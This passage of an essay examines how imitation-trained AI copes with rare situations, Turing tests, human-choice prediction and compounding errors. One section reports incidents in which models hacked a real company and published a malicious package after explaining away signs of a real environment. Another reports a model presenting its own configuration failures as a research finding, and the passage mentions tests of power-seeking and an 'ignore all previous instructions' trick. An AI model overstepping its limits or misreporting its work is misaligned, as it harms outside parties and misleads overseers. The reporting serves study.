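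Someone who observed only ordinary games would have little reason to suspect the problem, but an adversary can steer towards the ring repeatedly. The 3/n bound applies only to situations drawn the same way as those in the test, so it does not cover games against such an opponent.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

When the kinds of situation stay the same, developers can learn more from a clean test than the 3/n bound suggests. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have one chance in 1,000 of answering it on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this chance for each request in a test set and studied how the highest chances rise as the set grows. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest chance tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides that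 negative logarithm by roughly the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.03% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are about 8 and 4, so the figure halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be 2 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to chances of 14% and 37%. The developer would then have reason to expect the behaviour after release, even if the model had refused every request in the test.

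Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. They fitted the trend to the ten riskiest requests in each test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the requests.

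They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many sets of instructions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, though a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

A factor of ten is coarse, but it is much better than knowing only that nothing has gone wrong yet. The main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. They did not study users who find new applications or attackers who adapt to the model. A method like this could not have predicted the Go attack from a sample of ordinary games.

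### An exercise that wasn't a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had encountered a situation its tests had not covered. Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a model was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

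Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name like the fictional target's and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped once it detected that its environment was real.

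Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find a single cause in their training. Many of its training environments are simulations, and it suggests that this may have made the models too ready to assume they are in one when unsure. That assumption was correct in the simulated environments. A habit that suits the training distribution can therefore be very harmful in cases outside it.

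The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That is about one incident in 120 million. When Anthropic rebuilt a similar exercise in a simulator, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

The simulated rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly said their surroundings were fake. Even so, much of the huge gap between the two figures must come from how rarely the situation arose, since the transcripts covered many kinds of work. A model can have a very low overall failure rate and still fail most of the time in one particular situation. These models had all been through reinforcement learning, so the incidents are evidence about current training as a whole, not imitation alone.

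### People have edge cases too

Koopman accepts that people also meet situations they have never seen and handle them imperfectly, but he thinks they usually manage. They can reason from a general understanding of the world, and they often notice that something feels wrong and slow down while they work out what to do. On this account, a machine doesn't need to have seen every rare case, but it needs to recognise when it is in one. Koopman considers such recognition a serious weakness of machine learning, which tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

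Copies of one policy also have the same weaknesses, whereas people make different mistakes at different times. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes how Waymo's driverless taxis responded when much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark lights, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm the decision. So many cars asked at once that the replies came late, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. Each request was a cautious response to an unusual situation, but together the requests caused delays because the whole fleet was making them on the same day.

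The more hopeful reply is that what counts as rare depends on the training data. Koopman himself defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, even if it is common in the world. Rain is an edge case for a car trained only in sunshine, until its developers add enough rainy days to the data. Simulation can supply situations too dangerous or infrequent to record, but he warned in 2018 that it tests only what someone has thought of.

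Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later versions of GPT. Marcus agreed on his own blog that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had risen, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. The old lists can't settle the matter, because developers may have trained on those examples. Improvements that nobody had been aiming for would be stronger evidence.

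Anthropic offers some evidence that training on some situations can improve behaviour in others, a possibility that Koopman's example of 100,000 separate surprises leaves out. The tendency to explain away inconvenient facts had been falling across Anthropic's models before the company began to track it closely. In a follow-up experiment, the company gave a partly trained Mythos 5 more varied exercises in respecting boundaries. The resulting model had a median score of 2 for this kind of reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. The new exercises used reward, so the result doesn't show that more demonstrations would have had the same effect.

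## What human-like performance requires

Researchers often make "human-like" performance the goal, partly because people handle strange situations imperfectly but usually well enough. They use the term in at least four senses. Suppose a company trains a program on an accountant's emails and files. The program might write emails that clients can't distinguish from hers. It might make the same choices she would, including her usual mistakes. It might produce tax returns as accurate as hers by a different method. Or it might cope as she would when a client brings in receipts in a language she can't read. A program can meet one of these standards and fail another, so evidence about one may be weak evidence about the rest.

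### Fooling a judge

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this forecast was separate from the test, although people often treat its numbers as the pass mark. Turing began with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether judges would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place.

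The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far and sends the next line of that conversation. The machine would pass the Turing test because people wrote all its replies, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

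Block's machine is the extreme case of an imitator that memorises and never generalises, and nobody could build it. If the judge types 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each, the judge's side alone allows 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle. Possibility in principle is enough for his point about what intelligence means, but it casts little doubt on a real machine that passes, because a network that fits in a data centre must find replies in some far more compact way. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the same reasoning to argue that a limit on the machine's memory would answer Block.

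The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended even short Turing tests in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). The judge can ask about anything, so the machine can't prepare for the particular questions. Dennett's example was a sentence about a committee that refused a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Working out who "they" are takes some knowledge of committees and protests, and a judge can invent many such sentences. He therefore thought that a machine that passed a brief but unrestricted interrogation could almost certainly do a great deal else. This depends on the judge asking probing questions. Psychiatrists had once failed to tell a program called PARRY from paranoid patients, but Dennett was unimpressed because they had questioned it as politely as they would a patient.

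*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, first released in 2025) reports how modern models did in the three-party version of Turing's test. Each judge had five minutes to talk with a person on one side of a split screen and a machine on the other. Some models got background information, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the results of a later round that lasted fifteen minutes.

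| Machine | Time limit | Games in which the judge chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
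| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

A perfect copy of a person would be judged human 50% of the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the real person 73% of the time. GPT-4.5's messages therefore differed from people's, and they fitted the judges' idea of a person better, which makes the result more impressive as deception than as imitation. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, were harsher about an earlier result of this kind. They think an experiment in which a machine is judged human more often than people are shows signs of being badly run.

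Few judges asked the probing questions Dennett wanted. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen note that these strange messages may have pushed the models outside ordinary conversation, or that more skilful judges may have been more likely to use them.

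The models may have needed a persona because of how they were trained. After next-token prediction, they also learned from feedback, which usually teaches a model to write like a helpful assistant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, has since worked this out in Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), where it wrote its own role instructions from the same description of the experiment that the human players read.

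The test was in Finnish, which has far less text online than English, with no time limit and games of 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 couldn't decide. Many of those who were wrong had taken colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Judges did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or looked for known weaknesses of language models.

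Segersven and Henttonen counted the test as passed if judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with fewer games. Their results from 36 games are also consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time.

Machines that pass a simple test have sometimes failed under stricter conditions. Rahimov and colleagues objected that Jones and Bergen's participants switched between judging and answering, and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. They gave each person one role, checked that everyone understood the instructions, and paid the judge and the human witness a bonus if the judge chose correctly. A standard model that could pass a simple two-minute test failed this one, though it lasted only five minutes. Rahimov and colleagues also cite a study without a time limit in which judges spotted GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Passing for human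 is even harder in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), no spoken-dialogue system passed for human in more than 38% of its responses, while real speakers did in 87% of theirs in English and 70% in Chinese.

A model's ability to fake human experience seems to depend partly on how much people have written about that experience. In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experience was one of the least useful strategies for identifying the model, and they point out that training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Yet Segersven and Henttonen describe a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

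### Making the same choices and mistakes

A machine can fool a judge without behaving like any particular person, or even like the average person. A stricter standard requires the machine to make the same choices people make, including their mistakes.

Predicting a person's chess moves is very different from playing well. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players make a tempting capture that loses a piece, 30% find the best move, and the rest choose various other moves. A program designed to predict a weak player's move should pick the losing capture, even though a program designed to win should play the best move.

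In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained nine versions of a chess network called Maia to predict people's moves. Each version was trained on 12 million online games by players in a different rating band, with the bands running from 1,100 to 1,900. The training was behaviour cloning, with no reinforcement learning. Each version was most accurate for players rated close to its own band, and the best predicted about 52% of moves. Leela, a far stronger program that had learned by playing itself, never predicted more than about 46%. When the researchers let Maia look ahead, which normally makes a chess program stronger, its predictions got worse.

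An accuracy of 52% may also be closer to the highest possible accuracy than it seems. In the imagined position above, even a perfect model of weak players would guess the move correctly only 40% of the time, because the players choose different moves.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) tried something similar across much of experimental psychology. They collected 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, wrote them out as text, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which they called Centaur, to predict each choice. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It still predicted better when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example from spaceships to magic carpets.

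Critics have tested Centaur for differences from human behaviour. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a short-term memory test, and it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. A language model can access the whole list as it answers, so it will forget like a person only if it learns to from its training data. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept making the choices people had made under the original instructions.

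These objections are serious for Centaur as a theory of the mind but weaker against imitation in general, because both tests went beyond what the training examples covered. Adding examples of people forgetting digits or obeying odd instructions might fix those particular faults. But the objections show that a network can predict millions of choices well using a process that no person would use.

Copying one individual is harder than copying people in general. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work on "digital twins", which are language models given a particular person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with the person's own at only 0.20, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. In their own experiment, Wellyanto and colleagues gave a model ten years of one researcher's messages and had it impersonate the researcher to friends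 and colleagues, who picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed against a human impersonator, the friends picked the model in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

General competence doesn't require matching people's mistakes, and for most jobs an employer would rather not have them. Matching human behaviour closely matters more for safety, because Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator would not seize control depends on the machine making the choices a human would. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that only matches human results.

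### When an exact copy is impossible

Better data would not solve a problem Paul Christiano found with copying a person's choices. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he considers a person who takes three seconds to stack blocks and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses. A robot learning from this person needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

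The closest copy the robot can manage is to fail every time. The person sometimes fails and never stacks slowly, so slow stacking always looks wrong. The log loss leads to the same answer. Suppose that, however it is trained, the robot gives fast stacking a probability of only 0.001. If it fails on nearly every other attempt, its average loss is

−0.95 log 0.001 − 0.05 log 0.999 = 6.56.

If it instead stacks slowly about 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, the loss rises to 6.71. An action that never appears in the records does not improve the log loss, however useful that action is.

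If the records include only whether the tower stood, slow and fast stacking count as the same action and the difficulty disappears. But somebody has to decide that speed doesn't matter in stacking. It would matter a great deal for a robot catching a falling glass. A machine that can't copy a person exactly needs some way to tell which differences are important, and the demonstrations don't provide one.

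Christiano's own answer was to fall back on reward, where developers score the outcome or have a person rate how well each action does what the demonstrator meant to do. He thought this was sensible and the only approach anyone understood properly. But it loses much of the safety appeal of copying, which was the promise that the machine would never do anything its user wouldn't do.

The demonstrator can also adapt to the machine. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a follow-up by Christiano, describes a video game in which a second program learns to tell human play from machine play, and the machine is trained to fool it. If people sometimes collect a star that the machine can't reach, the second program may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The machine then keeps trying to reach stars and scores badly, even if it could match the human score in other ways. Christiano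 proposes that the human player stop collecting stars and look for a good way to play that the machine can copy. He suspects researchers already do this informally, by choosing tasks their systems can manage.

A stronger learner would also have less trouble. A robot that could stack quickly would copy the person. A language model has no such physical limit, since it can already produce any word that a writer can, but it may still be unable to work out what the writer knew. Easy words far outnumber hard facts in most answers, so they dominate the log loss, as ordinary driving scenes did, and training can favour a plausible answer over a correct one.

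### Getting the same results

In 2023, several groups tried to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's output. Human raters thought about 70% of the best copy's answers were as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the copies hardly improved on their base models and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and raters who didn't check the facts couldn't tell the difference.

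In one study, more examples of the same kind made little difference, but a better base model helped a lot, and examples of a particular task improved performance on that task. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small and learned mostly from finished answers. Yue and colleagues later found that a small model could solve problems it had previously failed after copying a stronger model's written reasoning. Unlike a finished answer, which shows only the conclusion, written reasoning gives the small model something it can use on the next problem.

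The models of late 2026 have much more than style, and researchers can now compare their results with those of paid staff. Epoch AI did this with its own work, testing six models on 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

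Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, this rises to 14%, and at 95% to 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model can improve for a long time before anyone can hand it the job, and then become usable quite quickly. Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

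A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six newer models still fell short of the employee standard on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

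Other comparisons are more favourable or at least show rapid change. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He excludes most whole jobs because computer work is only part of them, so his view conflicts less with Epoch's results than it first appears.

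All of these models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and none of the tests can separate the effects of the two. The tests do show that matching human results is much harder than matching human conversation. GPT-4.5 passed for human in five minutes of chat well before far more capable models could do a week's work at Epoch.

### How much of what people do needs general intelligence

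One explanation is that ordinary conversation requires little understanding. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in a 2017 blog post, *Better Babblers*. After many years of marking essays, he thought that the median student learns mostly "low order correlations", meaning which words go together and which combinations sound good. When those associations suggested the wrong answer to a question, most students got it wrong. He thought simple correlations also explained most polite conversation. In his view, machines could therefore learn to babble as well as people without learning to think, and people who wanted to seem clever would have to show some deeper understanding.

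In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), the mathematician Sarah Constantin described reading samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, which had been trained only to predict the next token. The text looked fine when she skimmed it, and she noticed the contradictions only when she read carefully. She concluded that GPT-2 could already pass a Turing test against people on autopilot, and that people do much of their reading and writing on autopilot.

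Hanson and Constantin relied on their own experience rather than measurements, but later tests fit their account. Judges who made small talk with GPT-4.5 rarely asked for anything that takes concentration, and tone swayed Gudibande's raters. If Hanson and Constantin are right, an imitator can match most recorded human behaviour, and so reach a low average loss, long before it can do what people do when they think hard.

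Jobs that consist mainly of routine may need much less general intelligence than their titles suggest, so an imitator could do them fairly soon. But many employers pay for a small part of what an employee does. An engineer may spend 95% of the week on routine and the rest noticing that a design won't work. A program that perfectly copies only the routine work can't replace her, even though it behaves like her nearly all the time.

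Hong and colleagues describe a failure in Epoch's October test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A model can learn to run an experiment and write it up from thousands of research papers. But those papers rarely record someone noticing a strange number and going back to check the settings, because researchers usually leave such mistakes out.

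### Coping where people would cope

The most important standard for general competence is coping in situations where people would cope, which includes noticing when something has gone wrong. A system can meet this standard without acting as people would. A driverless car that meets a flooded road can stop and call for help, even if most drivers would have turned round, and a program that can't read an accountant's shoebox of receipts can ask for a translator.

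*Beyond the Imitation Game*, an opinion piece on general intelligence, argues that machines should be judged by consistent success across many kinds of problem rather than by comparison with humans, since they may become capable in ways quite unlike ours. It seems right that a machine need not get its results the way a person does. But somebody still has to choose the problems, and what people can handle is the most practical guide to which ones a generally competent system should be able to solve.

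Coping is also the hardest of the four standards to test. A judge can run a Turing test in five minutes, and a tester can check a chess program's predictions against games people have already played. Testing how a machine deals with the unexpected requires a situation that nobody prepared it for. Epoch's graders learned something about GPT-6 Astra from the token budget problem because the model had created that problem itself.

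## Whether small copying errors grow over a long task

GPT-6 Astra's false finding began with one small mistake. Imitators seem especially prone to compounding errors like this, because a demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes provides few examples of recovery. A cloned driving policy that drifts towards the kerb may have had no examples of steering back in its training data. Most open-ended work takes many steps, so an imitator can't be generally competent if its errors keep growing. Theorists have reached very different conclusions about whether errors keep growing, depending on their assumptions.

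### One slip and everything after it

Suppose a policy chooses a different action from its demonstrator at a fraction e of the steps in a task of T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error, and the loss is 1 at every step from then on.

The first slip comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), because the policy has to get the previous t − 1 steps right. It then loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the possibilities:

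expected cost = eT + e(1 − e)(T − 1) + … + e(1 − e)^(T−1) ≤ eT²

The last step holds because each of the T terms is at most eT. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost of cloning can grow with the square of the task's length.

With an error rate of e = 1% per step and a task of T = 100 steps, the policy has a 37% chance of finishing without a slip. The bound on expected cost is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is the cost of failing at every step, so it guarantees nothing. The actual expected cost is about 37 if the first slip spoils every step from then on, compared with 1 if each slip spoils only its own step.

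A more accurate policy has the same problem on longer tasks. At e = 0.1%, the sum is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 368 for a task of 1,000, so the sum is 75 times as large when the task is ten times as long.

Errors usually do less harm in real tasks than the bound allows. Ross and Bagnell used an example to show that the bound can be reached, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would learn that example perfectly from a single demonstration. The example shows how much harm a given error rate can do, but not that cloning would have that error rate.

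Rajaraman and colleagues then constructed harder cases, in which the learner sometimes arrives somewhere it never saw in training and doesn't know what the demonstrator would do there or where any action leads. They proved that, in the worst case, no learner can avoid a performance loss that grows with T², even if it can ask the demonstrator questions during training. A learner that already knows how the world responds to each action can keep this loss growing no faster than T^1.5.

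### Asking the demonstrator for help

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that adds examples from the learner's own attempts. The learner first trains by ordinary cloning. It then attempts the task, and the demonstrator says what to do in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If a learner driving a car drifts towards the kerb, the next round of training includes the view from there and how to steer back.

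With this kind of training, the extra cost is at most

uTe,

where e is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. To see why, start with the demonstrator doing the whole task and hand over one step at a time to the learner. Each handover matters only when the two disagree, which happens with an average probability of e, and a disagreement adds at most u. After T handovers the extra cost is at most uTe.

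If a good driver can recover from any mistake with a loss of u = 3, then e = 1% and T = 100 give a bound of 3, compared with 100 for cloning. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to eT². DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. DAgger's error rate may also be higher than cloning's, because the learner must also learn what to do in situations the demonstrator never enters.

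Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where it learned to steer from a human player, and on Super Mario Bros., where it copied a planning program. It did better than earlier methods on both, without reinforcement learning. However, the demonstrator has to be available throughout training. Language models trained on internet text can't meet this requirement, because nobody can ask the people who wrote that text how they would continue a model's half-finished paragraph.

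### Are language models doomed?

In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, applied similar reasoning to language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

He called these models "doomed" and thought only a major redesign could fix the problem. If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens.

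Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The assumption about repair probably matters most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10% chance of recovering at each token. It will be on track about 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time in a long text, regardless of the exact length. LeCun's formula gives it about one chance in 23,000 of a correct 1,000-token answer. The results differ so much because the formula counts any slip as failure, even one the model later corrects. Miranda proposes fitting error models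 with and without repair to real results, especially for systems with a proof checker.

The chance of error also differs greatly between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are risky, and each has a 1% chance of error, the answer is right 82% of the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds that a single wrong token is certain to ruin an output only if the output has to match a target exactly. In ordinary language, the serious errors are those that commit the model to a meaning it can't later correct.

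In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can make a wrong estimate and then revise it, so errors don't only accumulate. LeCun's defender replied with a better argument for LeCun's side. If a model differs even slightly from human writers at each token, the defender said, its long outputs will become less and less like anything in its training data, and it will have no examples of how to continue. Another commenter answered that a text can be a very unlikely sequence of words and still make sense.

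The defender expected models to do best where people correct themselves in public, as they do with grammar, and worst with scientific papers, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are evidence against this being a limit on current models, but those models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

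Experiments with language models confirm part of the worry. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. Within 15 turns, however, even the best of this group, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

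The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn, whereas LeCun assumed a constant error rate e. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more of them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history contained no mistakes, but past mistakes still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction causes this, since the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake.

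*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for this kind of feedback:

chance of error at step t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

Here q is the error rate when everything so far is correct, and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise it. With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the error rate reaches about 7% by step 100. The paper gives the formula as an intuition and doesn't estimate c from data.

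The effect disappeared in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward may have taught them to look for the right total instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. But these models also worked on each turn without looking back at their earlier answers, and deleting the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reward.

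Written reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. When the researchers gave models many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six without written reasoning. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, could add 2,176 with it and be right at least 80% of the time.

More hopefully, Sinha and colleagues also conclude from LeCun's formula that a small improvement, barely visible on a short test, can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693.

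### When longer demonstrations help

The classic bound treats the error rate as fixed. Foster and colleagues studied how far training would lower that rate if the learner cloned whole demonstrations using the log loss.

The log loss on a demonstration is −log of the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence of actions. A policy that slips 1% of the time gives a 100-step demonstration a probability of 37%, for a loss of about 1. For a 1,000-step demonstration, the probability is about 1 in 23,000 and the loss is about 10. Slips have more chances to do harm in a longer task, but the longer demonstrations also provide more evidence during training against a policy that slips.

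Foster and colleagues proved that under certain conditions these two effects cancel. Up to a constant factor, the learner's shortfall from its demonstrator is then at most

R × log M / n,

where R is the largest total reward the task can give, n is the number of demonstrations, and M is the number of different policies the learner could end up with. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a maximum reward of 1, the formula gives 0.014 for a task of 100 steps or of 10,000. A neural network can represent far more policies than anyone can count, so for networks a measure of their complexity replaces log M.

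One condition is realizability, which means that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. When it can't, theorists call the learner misspecified. Christiano's block-stacking robot, which was too slow to do what the person did, is a simple example.

The other conditions are whether the maximum reward grows with the length of the task and whether the same rules apply throughout. A mathematics problem that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a maximum reward of 1, however long the solution is. If every step can earn a point, the maximum is the number of steps, T. A learner copying a driver has one policy to learn if the driver follows the same rules for the whole journey, and T policies if the rules change at every step. The shortfall grows with the length of the task as follows.

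| | Same rules at every step | Separate rules for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | no growth | in proportion to T |
| Every step can earn reward | in proportion to T | in proportion to T² |

The bottom right cell covers the case in which Rajaraman and colleagues found that no learner could avoid error growing as T², so the two theorems agree. It seems more natural to assume that drivers and writers follow a fixed set of rules, and a neural network normally uses the same weights at every step.

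The table is also based on a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. When the choices vary, as they did at the amber light, the shortfall can shrink more slowly as demonstrations are added, and halving it may take four times as many. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, a learner that can question the demonstrator does no better in the worst case than one that learns from recordings.

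The researchers tested the theory with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider. The demonstrators had been trained with reinforcement learning, but the learners only imitated them. For a given number of demonstrations, the learners' shortfall as a share of the possible reward was no larger on longer tasks, and in BeamRider it was slightly smaller. A simplified test with text gave broadly the same result, though less clearly.

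### Why robots are harder

Foster's proof requires the learner to match its demonstrator exactly most of the time. A language model can reproduce a writer's exact words, but a robot copying a steering angle of 3.2714 degrees will almost never produce exactly that number, so it doesn't meet this requirement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows what can happen in such cases.

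"The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous" proves that in some systems, the errors of any smooth, deterministic copy of a demonstrator grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even under conditions that seem to make imitation easy. The systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away quickly, both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator does. The demonstrator's policy is also smooth, so similar situations lead to similar actions.

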